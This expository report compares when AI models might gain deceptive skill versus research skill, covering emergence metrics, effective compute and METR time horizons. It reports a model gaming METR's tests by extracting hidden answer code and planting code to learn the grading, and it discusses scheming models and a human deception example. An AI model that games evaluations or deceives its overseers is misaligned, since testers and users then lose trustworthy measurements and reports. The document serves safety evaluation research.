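accuracy ≈ p^L

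The probability p of getting each token right can rise smoothly with scale while accuracy on the whole answer stays near zero over a wide range and then rises sharply. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 increases accuracy only from 1% to 8%, but raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 increases accuracy from 17% to 59%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. On problems with four- or five-digit answers, accuracy appeared to jump as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved steadily. A test with few questions also cannot distinguish a 1% success rate from zero. When they generated more questions, every model in the family did better than chance, including the smaller ones that had seemed to score zero.

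In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One requires an answer that matches the correct one exactly, and the other requires the model to assign the highest probability to the correct option.

The same thing could easily happen in a deception test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four models of increasing size raise an opponent's confidence in a false story to 30%, 40%, 49% and 55%. If the tester counts a success only when the opponent thinks the story is more likely true than false, the first three models score zero and the fourth succeeds. Deception would seem to emerge in the largest model, although confidence rose only 6 points from the third model to the fourth, compared with 10 points from the first to the second.

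In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that the strict score is often the one that matters. For example, 37 is not a useful answer to 15 + 23. Wei also says that nobody had yet managed to use smoother measures to predict when the strict score would rise sharply. In one BIG-Bench task, converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, even a measure of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer showed a sharp bend when plotted against scale.

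Other researchers have found sudden changes that a strict scoring rule cannot explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) compares models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, instead of by size. It scores copies of models saved at different points in training on two broad knowledge tests. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, and this threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability the models gave to the right answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a model's vocabulary and word patterns changed abruptly at the same point in training.

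The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) considers Schaeffer and colleagues' numerical cutoff for calling an ability emergent notably strict. A strict cutoff would make emergence look rarer, but the hand-labelled cases behind the 92% figure do not depend on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. It considers it an open question which changes in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model.

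To rank the two skills, we need the scale at which each reaches the chosen pass mark, whether performance improves smoothly or suddenly. The metric dispute still matters because scoring one skill strictly and the other leniently will push their thresholds apart. Also, if both skills score near zero under strict rules, a softer measure may be the only evidence of which is closer to the pass mark, although Wei notes that it may not predict when the model will reach that mark.

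### Longer tasks have higher thresholds

The argument about tokens also applies to the steps of a plan. Suppose a task has n steps, the model succeeds at each with probability p, one failure ruins the result, and the steps are independent. The model completes the task with probability p^n. For this to equal one half,

p = 0.5^(1/n)

With five steps, p must be 0.5^(1/5), or 87.1%. With 50 steps it must be 0.5^(1/50), or 98.6%. The same calculation works for a 90% pass mark.

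| Number of steps | Accuracy per step for 50% success | Accuracy per step for 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 87.1% | 97.9% |
| 50 | 98.6% | 99.8% |

Going from five steps to 50 thus means cutting the error rate per step from 12.9% to 1.4%. How much extra scale that takes depends on how quickly errors fall as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a model of N parameters whose chance of getting a single token right is

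p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

where c is a constant and α is a negative number that sets how fast the errors shrink. Applied to steps, this gives a success rate of exp(−n(N/c)^α) on the whole task, which reaches one half when

N = c × (n / ln 2)^(1/|α|)

A task ten times as long therefore needs a model 10^(1/|α|) times as large. The model must be ten times as large if α is −1, and a hundred times as large if α is −0.5. The longer task may have no steps harder than those in the shorter one.

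The number of steps in each task could decide whether deception or research ranks as harder. Each of Hagendorff's stories ends in one choice between two options, while a research project might involve 50 steps. Models would then manage deception at a much smaller scale than research, even if an average step of research were no harder than an average lie. A tester could produce the opposite order by comparing a lie that has to survive 50 rounds of questioning with a single research calculation.

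The formula probably overstates the difficulty of long research tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their independence assumption is false, and a researcher can often notice a mistake and fix it. A deceiver may be able to explain away a slip too, but once the opponent is suspicious, every later step gets harder. Counting steps misses this difference, so a fair test would have to match the tasks on how far they allow recovery as well as on length.

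*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) shows how errors compound in practice. It tests models on problems about Korean holidays, ages and calendars, in two sets that require five steps and up to seven steps. A typical problem asks for the lunar date three days after somebody's birthday, given a remark about the birthday made on a national holiday. Models trained with less than about 2 × 10^25 FLOP solved almost none of the problems. Above that level scores rose sharply, and OpenAI's o1 had the highest average, at 45%.

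The researchers then checked how models did at each step. They fitted a straight line to the results of the weaker models and used it to predict those of the top five. The predictions worked for every step except the last. In one set of problems, the last step is a simple division, which is not a new ability for a large model. Son and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that small errors accumulated along the way and that breaking the problems into smaller steps would make the jump disappear.

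With 50 questions in each set, a model that solves 1% of such questions would have about a 60% chance of scoring zero. The 20 models also came from many developers, which makes the threshold less certain. Which set was harder depended on who had trained the model, even though the sets were two kinds of Korean puzzle, far more alike than deception and research. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 34% of the date problems and 8% of the zodiac problems, while Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B solved 4% of the date problems and 20% of the zodiac problems.

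### Adjusting compute for better algorithms

Raw compute is a poor scale for comparing models from different years because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount. Effective compute corrects for this by measuring how much compute an older training method would have needed to produce an equally good model. For example, if a new method uses 10^24 FLOP to match a model that took the old method 10^25 FLOP, the new model has an effective compute of 10^25 FLOP relative to the old method.

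Ho and colleagues, whose capability scale the previous section described, relate a model's capability C to its training compute F by

C = k ln F + b

The number k is how much capability rises when compute grows by a fixed factor, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b₀ is the value for an older reference method, effective compute E follows by asking what compute would give the same C with that method:

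E = F × exp((b − b₀) / k)

To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's openly available LLaMA models, since the models within each family share a training recipe. They then tracked how b rose over time among the best models. On average, the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold each year. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, it fell about ninefold each year, with a range from 3 to 40.

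These estimates, published in late 2025, are very uncertain. The sixfold figure ranges from 1, meaning no improvement, to 50. Much of the spread comes from k. The first two LLaMA families gave k values of 0.18 and 0.20, with annual gains of about fivefold and fourfold. LLaMA 3.1 gave 0.12 and a twentyfold gain. Ho and colleagues trust this estimate less, but they found no good reason to exclude it. Each family contained only four models.

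A skill's threshold is the effective compute at which models reach the pass mark. To find it, a tester would plot each model's success rate against the logarithm of its effective compute, fit a logistic curve, and read off where the curve crosses 50%. Doing this for deception and for research gives two thresholds, E_d and E_r, and the gap between the skills is the ratio E_r / E_d. A ratio of 10 means research takes ten times as much effective compute as deception.

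The same relation converts a gap in capability into a gap in compute. In the previous section's invented example, research was 0.36 units harder than deception. With the average k of 0.168, research would take exp(0.36 / 0.168), or about 8.5, times as much compute as deception. The factor is 6 with the LLaMA 2 value of k and 20 with the LLaMA 3.1 value. So two testers who agreed on both difficulties but used different values of k could disagree about threefold on how much more compute research takes.

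### How long a tenfold gap would last

Converting such a ratio into months requires two growth rates. If training compute at the frontier grows by a factor g each year and algorithms make it h times more efficient each year, effective compute grows by g × h. A gap of ratio R then lasts

t = ln R / ln(g × h) years

Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year, which is close to the rate Ho and colleagues' figures imply. The best models gained 0.55 capability units a year, about 0.30 of which came from better algorithms. The remaining 0.25 requires compute to grow by a factor of exp(0.25 / 0.168), or about 4.5, a year. This is only a consistency check, because Ho and colleagues did not calculate the two gains from exactly the same set of models.

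If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and a tenfold gap lasts ln 10 / ln 15 = 0.85 years, about 10 months. If they improve 50-fold, effective compute grows 250-fold and the gap lasts about 5 months. At the central estimate of sixfold, the gap lasts about 8 months. At the lowest estimate, no algorithmic progress, it would last about 17 months.

The duration of a gap is less uncertain when the gap is measured on the capability scale. The previous section's gap of 0.36 units lasts about eight months whatever the value of k. A tenfold gap in compute covers less capability when k is low, and a low k also leads to a high estimate of algorithmic progress, which is why the compute gap lasts less time under the higher estimates. A tester with both measurements should therefore use capability units to predict time and compute to compare models trained alike.

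All these figures assume that the trends continue. Ho and colleagues mention two reasons why they might not. Growth in compute could slow down, and AI systems could speed up AI research. If compute grew only twofold a year while algorithms still improved sixfold, a tenfold gap would last 11 months instead of 8. If automated research doubled the yearly improvement in algorithms to twelvefold while compute kept growing fivefold, the gap would last under 7 months. The second case matters more when deception comes first, because the models that helped to close the gap would already be able to deceive the people relying on their work.

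### One conversion factor may not fit both skills

The calculation so far assumes that a better algorithm brings the same gain for every skill. That may be roughly true of improvements in pre-training, the first and most general stage, in which a model learns to predict text. It is much less likely to be true of improvements in post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions, reason through problems or use tools.

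Developers can reward a model for a correct proof or for code that passes its tests, which may improve research skill far more than deceptive skill. Suppose that deception initially takes 10^25 FLOP and research takes 10^26. A new kind of post-training then makes compute 30 times as effective for research but only twice as effective for deception. The thresholds fall to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for research and 5 × 10^24 for deception, so research now comes first. Applying one average factor to both would still give the wrong order, with research taking ten times as much compute as deception.

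This worry already applies to recent models. Every model that advanced the frontier on Ho and colleagues' scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem before answering. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published figures for either. Yet its capability at the high reasoning setting is 2.65, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. If the two had used equal compute, the average k would put GPT-5's effective compute about 28 times higher. That figure reflects an average over many benchmarks, and GPT-5 may not have gained as much at lying.

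Deception might have gained a good deal from prompting models to reason step by step, since reasoning about what other people know is useful for deceiving them. This prompting greatly improved GPT-4's results on Hagendorff's second-order stories. But it did almost nothing for ChatGPT, and it helped GPT-4 much more on stories about rooms than on stories about boxes. So the benefit of a technique can vary with the model and the task, even for a single skill.

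The value of a technique can also change with scale. Wei and colleagues describe a method of training models to follow instructions. It made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the benefit in smaller models with a different design. Ho and colleagues assume in their formula that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but they acknowledge that they had too little data to test this.

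Reasoning models use extra compute while answering, which is not included in training compute. A tester therefore has to set the compute budget for answering separately and keep it comparable for deception and research.

### A controlled comparison

A cleaner experiment would use a single family of models with the same design and training data, in many more sizes than the four in each LLaMA family. The researchers would also save checkpoints, which are copies of each model, at regular points during training. Closely spaced checkpoints would narrow the kind of uncertainty left by GPT-3's jump from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. The researchers would plot results against pre-training loss as well as compute, because a half-trained large model is not the same as a fully trained small one.

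The researchers would make two copies of each checkpoint and fine-tune one on deception tasks and the other on research tasks. Fine-tuning on deception would reduce the risk of mistaking a refusal to lie for an inability to lie. Both copies could get the same number of examples or the same amount of compute, but either choice might still favour the skill that pre-training had already taught better. It would be safer to increase the amount of training for both copies together, reporting the results at each level, until further training no longer helps either one.

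Both copies would then take new tests of both skills. Every deception test would use the same opponent, and the tasks would have similar numbers of steps and similar chances to recover from a mistake. Each test would need several hundred problems to distinguish a low success rate from zero. Testing each copy on the skill it wasn't trained on would directly measure how much training for research improves deception, which anyone using a single conversion factor has to assume.

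The experiment would be expensive, and a model family small enough for an academic group to train could do only the simplest research. The group would have to extrapolate the thresholds for top-level work from scores near zero. A developer could run the experiment on frontier models, but it would have to create skilled deceivers on purpose and keep them contained. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with a second training recipe. If research came first under one recipe and deception under the other, developers could influence the order by changing how they train their models.

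## Measuring both skills in human working time

Human working time is easier to understand than capability scores or training compute, which are hard to interpret without knowing how researchers calculated them. Readers don't need technical knowledge to understand that a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two hours. People can also time themselves on very different tasks, such as debugging a program, checking a proof or preparing a lie. If the tasks that take people longer are also consistently harder for models, testers can measure deception and research in hours and compare them directly.

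Longer software tasks are harder for models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, timed people on a large set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) report that the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded. The success rate fell by about 7 percentage points each time task length doubled. Ho and colleagues found that the time horizons METR calculates from these results also rise with general capability scores.

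### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the task. The model usually takes much less time than a person on tasks it can do, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works for two hours.

The method starts with tasks that a computer can score, and Kwa and colleagues used 170 of them. One of the shortest, picking out a particular type of file from a list of four, takes a person about three seconds. A longer one, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Most of the tasks are software work, and seven are research engineering problems in machine learning.

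METR then pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR's researchers estimate the length.

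Each model attempts each task six to eight times, with software that lets it run commands and use tools. METR counts each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, success means reaching a threshold based on human performance. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope. This is an item response model in which log₂ h is the ability and log₂ t is the difficulty, except that the difficulties come from timing people instead of from the models' own results. With logarithms to base 2, β measures the effect of doubling a task's length. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability p gives

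t(p) = h × 2^(−ln(p / (1 − p)) / β)

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, roughly the average in Kwa and colleagues' data. It succeeds at 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 60 × 2^(−1.386 / 0.6), or about 12 minutes. This fits Kwa and colleagues' finding that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

A model's even chance of success at its horizon is an average across tasks of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with an estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Similarly, a model with a one-hour deception horizon could always fool one kind of opponent and never fool another.

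### The values so far

In January 2026, METR published new estimates based on a larger set of 228 tasks. Each estimate has an interval showing how much it could change with a different sample of similar tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
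| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

Among models released since 2023, the longest horizon had doubled about every 131 days. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, lowering recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of a little over an hour.

Models then became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, but The Decoder points out that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR has warned since May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR also had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest.

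In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for a ranking because a horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how well models do the kinds of research that nobody can score automatically.

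### Other kinds of work

Deception has little in common with software engineering, so the method would have to work on very different tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied it to nine existing benchmarks. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on software, science questions and mathematics contests. On visual computer use, where a model operates programs and websites much as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

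If deception were like computer use, a model with a 100-minute research horizon would have a deception horizon of one to two and a half minutes. The gap could have a trivial cause. In one computer-use benchmark, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, though clicking accurately takes a person almost no time. Models might be held back in the same way by some part of deception that people barely notice, such as remembering who has heard which story. Or that part might be easy for models, in which case their deception horizon could be longer than their research horizon.

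These estimates are rough. METR used published scores instead of running new experiments, and several benchmarks had no timed human attempts. When only a model's overall score was available, METR could not estimate the slope, β, so it assumed a value of 0.6.

A horizon is also meaningful only if human time predicts success. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half the models had a β below 0.25. At that value, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so a model that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks would succeed at 44% of two-hour tasks. With a β of 0.1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about two seconds, which is about 15,000 times shorter.

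Other measures of a task's size can be poor predictors of whether a model will succeed. On one set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating this decline, METR estimated that success would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. In another benchmark, even the length of the relevant parts of a video made almost no difference. METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI's o1 did about equally well whatever the client had paid. METR had expected price to reflect the time a job takes, and has no explanation for this result.

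### What to time in a deception

Timing for a software task ends when a person hands in a working solution. It's less clear when to stop timing a deception, because a lie that people believe today may be discovered next month.

Suppose an engineer skipped a required safety test on a pressure sensor and wants an inspector to believe she ran it. She spends five hours planning, which includes finding out which records the inspector compares, what real readings look like and what her colleagues might mention. Entering false readings and answering the inspector's questions takes ten minutes. The inspector then has to go on believing her for six months, or about 1,000 working hours, until the company replaces the sensor.

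The table shows the success rate METR's formula gives for a model with a five-hour horizon and a β of 0.6, depending on what the tester times.

| What the tester times | Length | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out the deception | 10 minutes | 95% |
| Planning it | 5 hours | 50% |
| The period it must survive | 6 months | 1% |

The same model would succeed at 23% of research tasks that take a person 20 hours. The deception therefore ranks as easier than this research if the tester times the planning or the execution, but much harder if the tester counts the six months.

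METR's procedure suggests timing all the work but not the waiting. The engineer's deception would then take five hours and ten minutes. If the inspector never asks about the sensor again, the six months of waiting require no more skill from her, just as an hour-long video may be no harder than a short one. The waiting still affects whether she succeeds, so a tester could count the deception as a success only if the inspector still believes her after six months.

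If the inspector comes back every month with new questions, the time the engineer spends answering them should count as working time. METR counts something as one long task only if people couldn't easily split it into independent parts. By that standard, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. The engineer's monthly answers are one long task if each has to be consistent with everything she said before, but separate short tasks if a colleague who knew only that the test was supposedly done could answer any of them.

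How long a task takes also depends on how well the person knows the situation. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, someone who knew the inspector and the records well would need between 17 minutes and an hour to plan what takes the engineer five hours. If a tester timed deception with insiders and research with newcomers, deception would look shorter for that reason alone.

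Failed attempts are harder to account for in deception than in research. METR's original method leaves them out, so if three of four people fail to fool the inspector, the task's length is the time taken by the one who succeeds. In its comparison across domains, METR adjusted for failures where it had the data. For example, people completed 72% of the tasks in one computer-use benchmark, so METR divided their times by 0.72. With the same adjustment, a five-hour deception that succeeds one time in four would count as a 20-hour task. That makes sense if people can keep trying until they succeed, but an inspector who has caught an engineer once will be much less likely to believe them the next time.

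Human working time also doesn't account for how wary the opponent is. The engineer might spend the same five hours whether the inspector is careless or suspicious, but her chances of success would be very different. Peters (2025), in *Scrapped Proposal*, suggested a "deception horizon" based on human working time, but abandoned it within months when it failed in practice.

### Cheating on the research scale

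A time horizon is supposed to measure useful work, but a model may pass a test by breaking its rules. METR (2026) faced this problem in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its early submissions that revealed how METR would test its work.

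| How METR treats cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, that gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research.

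If cheating counts as success, the score mixes research skill with skill at beating the test. Counting it as failure can underrate research skill, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to solve the problem honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR without data on several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR also says that the wording of the instructions can change how often models cheat, so a time horizon may depend on wording as well as skill.

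This matters even more when the other skill under test is deception. A model that passes off a stolen answer as its own work may be trying to deceive the tester, who could then count the attempt as a failure at research and a success at deception. This single habit would lower the model's research horizon and raise its deception horizon. The testers would have to set a common rule for such attempts in advance, and recalculate both horizons without them to see whether the order changes.

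### Problems with comparing horizons

Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, listed its limitations in January 2026 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 then had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all the models take the same tasks and an unusually hard set lowers all their horizons together. Comparing deception with research would lose this advantage, because the two horizons would come from different tasks.

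The curve itself introduces error. As an experiment, METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were better than the real ones. Occasional failures on easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon. When METR tried other reasonable curves, the estimates for this model differed by a factor of about 1.5. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve, and calls human time "a very imperfect proxy" for how hard a task is for models.

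ErnestScribbler (2026), a critic outside METR, calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that including people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had already acknowledged that including them would lengthen the tasks, but explained that METR left them out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler also calculates that a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would raise or lower horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and METR also trusts its trend more than any single horizon. But a ranking of deception and research would depend on the horizons themselves, which are the less reliable part of the method.

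METR's formula assumes that every doubling in human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and refitted the data from 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty for models barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If deception followed the same pattern, a lie that takes a person 3 minutes would be about as hard for a model as one that takes 30. But deception might follow a different pattern, and then a doubling in human time would add different amounts of difficulty for the two skills.

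A schemer needs a high success rate, and horizon estimates are least certain at high success rates. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and at an 80% pass mark the hard ones lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. Kwa replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the curve already reflects much of this variation. The critic agreed that the post had misdescribed METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the critic had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty.

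The 80% horizon is therefore seriously disputed, and a schemer may need to succeed far more than 80% of the time. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with almost no scoring mistakes, whereas METR has 228 tasks in total.

The tasks are also tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models can handle much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length. But in their data, which ended in early 2025, performance improved at similar rates on messy and tidy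 tasks. Deception is messy in most of the ways they describe, since it involves another agent, a changing situation and little clear feedback. Testing deception in a simple game and research in a real laboratory would therefore make deception look easier relative to research.

### When equal horizons would mean equal difficulty

Suppose a tester overcomes these problems and finds that a model has a two-hour horizon for both deception and research. For that model, deceptions that take a skilled person two hours are as hard, on average, as research that takes two hours. If β is also the same for both skills, the two skills also match at every other task length and pass mark. The result would extend to other models only if the tester found equal horizons in them too.

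Models could still acquire the two skills at different times, because the deception that developers fear and the research they want may take different amounts of work. Suppose the deception takes a skilled person eight hours and the research takes a month, which METR counts as 167 working hours. If both horizons start at two hours, the deception horizon has to double twice and the research horizon about 6.4 times. If both double every 131 days, the model's successors reach a 50% success rate at the deception in about nine months and at the research in about 27 months.

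Deception could come first even if the model's deception horizon is much shorter than its research horizon. A deception horizon 50 times shorter would be 2.4 minutes. If the feared deception takes ten minutes of human work, the horizon again has to double only about twice, which takes nine months.

This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. In METR's comparison across domains, horizons doubled about every three months on one set of mathematics problems, but about every 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. If the deception horizon doubled every 20 months, it would take about 41 months to reach ten minutes, and models would manage the month-long research first.

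## Rating difficulty by human judgement and human performance

Like deception, mathematical research has no natural duration. A mathematician may find the decisive idea in a minute after months of failure. Rating the difficulty of such tasks directly avoids having to decide when timing should start and stop.

The easiest way to rate a task's difficulty is to have an expert guess how hard it looks, which is possible even for problems that nobody has solved. A tester can also measure the share of people who succeed at the task. This relies on performance instead of opinion, and it puts tasks as different as telling a lie and proving a theorem on the same scale. A third option is a rubric that describes what tasks at each level demand, so the tester can match the task to a description. A rubric shows why a task is hard as well as how hard it is, and it can be used before any person or model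 has attempted the task.

### Eighteen scales of demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rubrics. Each of its 18 rubrics rates one kind of demand from 0 (none) to 5+ (very high) and gives three example tasks per level. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal expression and mind modelling (working out what others believe, want and intend). Five cover knowledge, from everyday facts to formal sciences such as mathematics. The other two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, both of which can make it harder without requiring more skill. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

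The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. For knowledge, they roughly follow the stages of education from elementary school to graduate study. Zhou and colleagues estimated from education statistics that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, and they adopted this as a rule of thumb for every scale. By this rule, about one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, one in 1,000 at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5.

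OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. To check these ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 50 items per scale, with three people rating each item. Their agreement with one another averaged 0.83 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. After they discussed their differences, the agreement between their consensus ratings and GPT-4o's was 0.86. All five were authors of the study, so agreement among outsiders might be lower.

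A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Very few items demand only one ability, so the researchers isolate each scale as well as they can. To measure knowledge of natural science at level 3, for example, they keep items rated 3 on that scale and no higher than 3 on any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve. For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B, nearly 3,800 items qualified, and the curve crossed 50% at level 4.3.

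Unlike ability in an item response model, an ability measured this way does not depend on which other models took the test. It also depends less on the mix of easy and hard items. If the testers repeated the level-5 items 500 times, Llama's average score would fall from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

The top of the scale is less reliable. The study tested 15 models, including OpenAI's o1, and the best of them still succeeded fairly often at level 5, the highest level in the rubrics. To complete the curve, the researchers assumed that success falls to zero by level 20 and gave this assumption half the total weight in the fit. An estimated ability well above 5 therefore depends heavily on the assumption.

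### How well the ratings predict success

Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical predictor for each model to estimate its chance of success on each item from the item's 19 ratings. They compared these predictors with one based on the words in the question and with a language model they fine-tuned to make the same forecast. The table gives the average chance that a predictor ranks an item the model solved above one it failed (random guessing gives 0.5).

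| What the predictor uses | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Words in the question | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on new benchmarks, where a tester of deception would need them. The last row comes from the supplement to a later version of the study, which *Nature* published in 2026 under the same title. There Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) show that three features unrelated to any particular skill provide more than half of the improvement over guesswork. The other 16 ratings do almost as well without them, scoring 0.73 on new benchmarks, so the two groups of ratings carry much of the same information. The later version keeps the 18 rubrics and also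 tests two older classifications of tasks, including Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to sort questions by the kind of thinking they require. Both classifications predicted success less well than the new scales in a simple formula that compares abilities with demands.

These results provide little evidence about deception. Only about 300 of the 16,108 items test mind modelling, and the mind-modelling rating contributed least to the predictions. The researchers also left out tasks that require long written answers or have several valid solutions, which excludes most realistic deceptions and much conceptual research.

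### Rating a lie and a research problem

The deception task is the previous section's example, in which an engineer wants an inspector to believe she ran a safety test that she skipped. The research task is to find out why a training method that improves small language models makes larger ones worse, and to confirm the explanation by experiment. The ratings below are illustrative and cover seven of the 18 scales.

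| Scale | Deceiving the inspector | Explaining the training failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mind modelling | 4 | 1 |
| Verbal expression | 3 | 3 |
| Forming new concepts | 2 | 4 |
| Critical thinking | 3 | 4 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 3 | 0 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 1 | 4 |

Some of these ratings follow examples in the rubrics. Adapting a known solution to a similar problem is level 2 for forming concepts, while developing and testing complex hypotheses is level 4. Designing a study to compare two teaching methods, with controls for bias, is level 4 for critical thinking. Choosing from a list of answers is level 1 for verbal expression. In Hagendorff's burglar stories, the model picks one of two rooms or boxes, so the stories would rate well below the engineer's conversation with the inspector on that scale.

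The research requires more abstraction, critical thinking, mathematics and formal science, while the deception requires more insight into another person and more knowledge of engineering, so neither task is harder on every scale. One task is clearly at least as hard as another only if it requires at least as much on every scale. Such a ranking is called a partial order because it leaves some pairs of tasks unranked.

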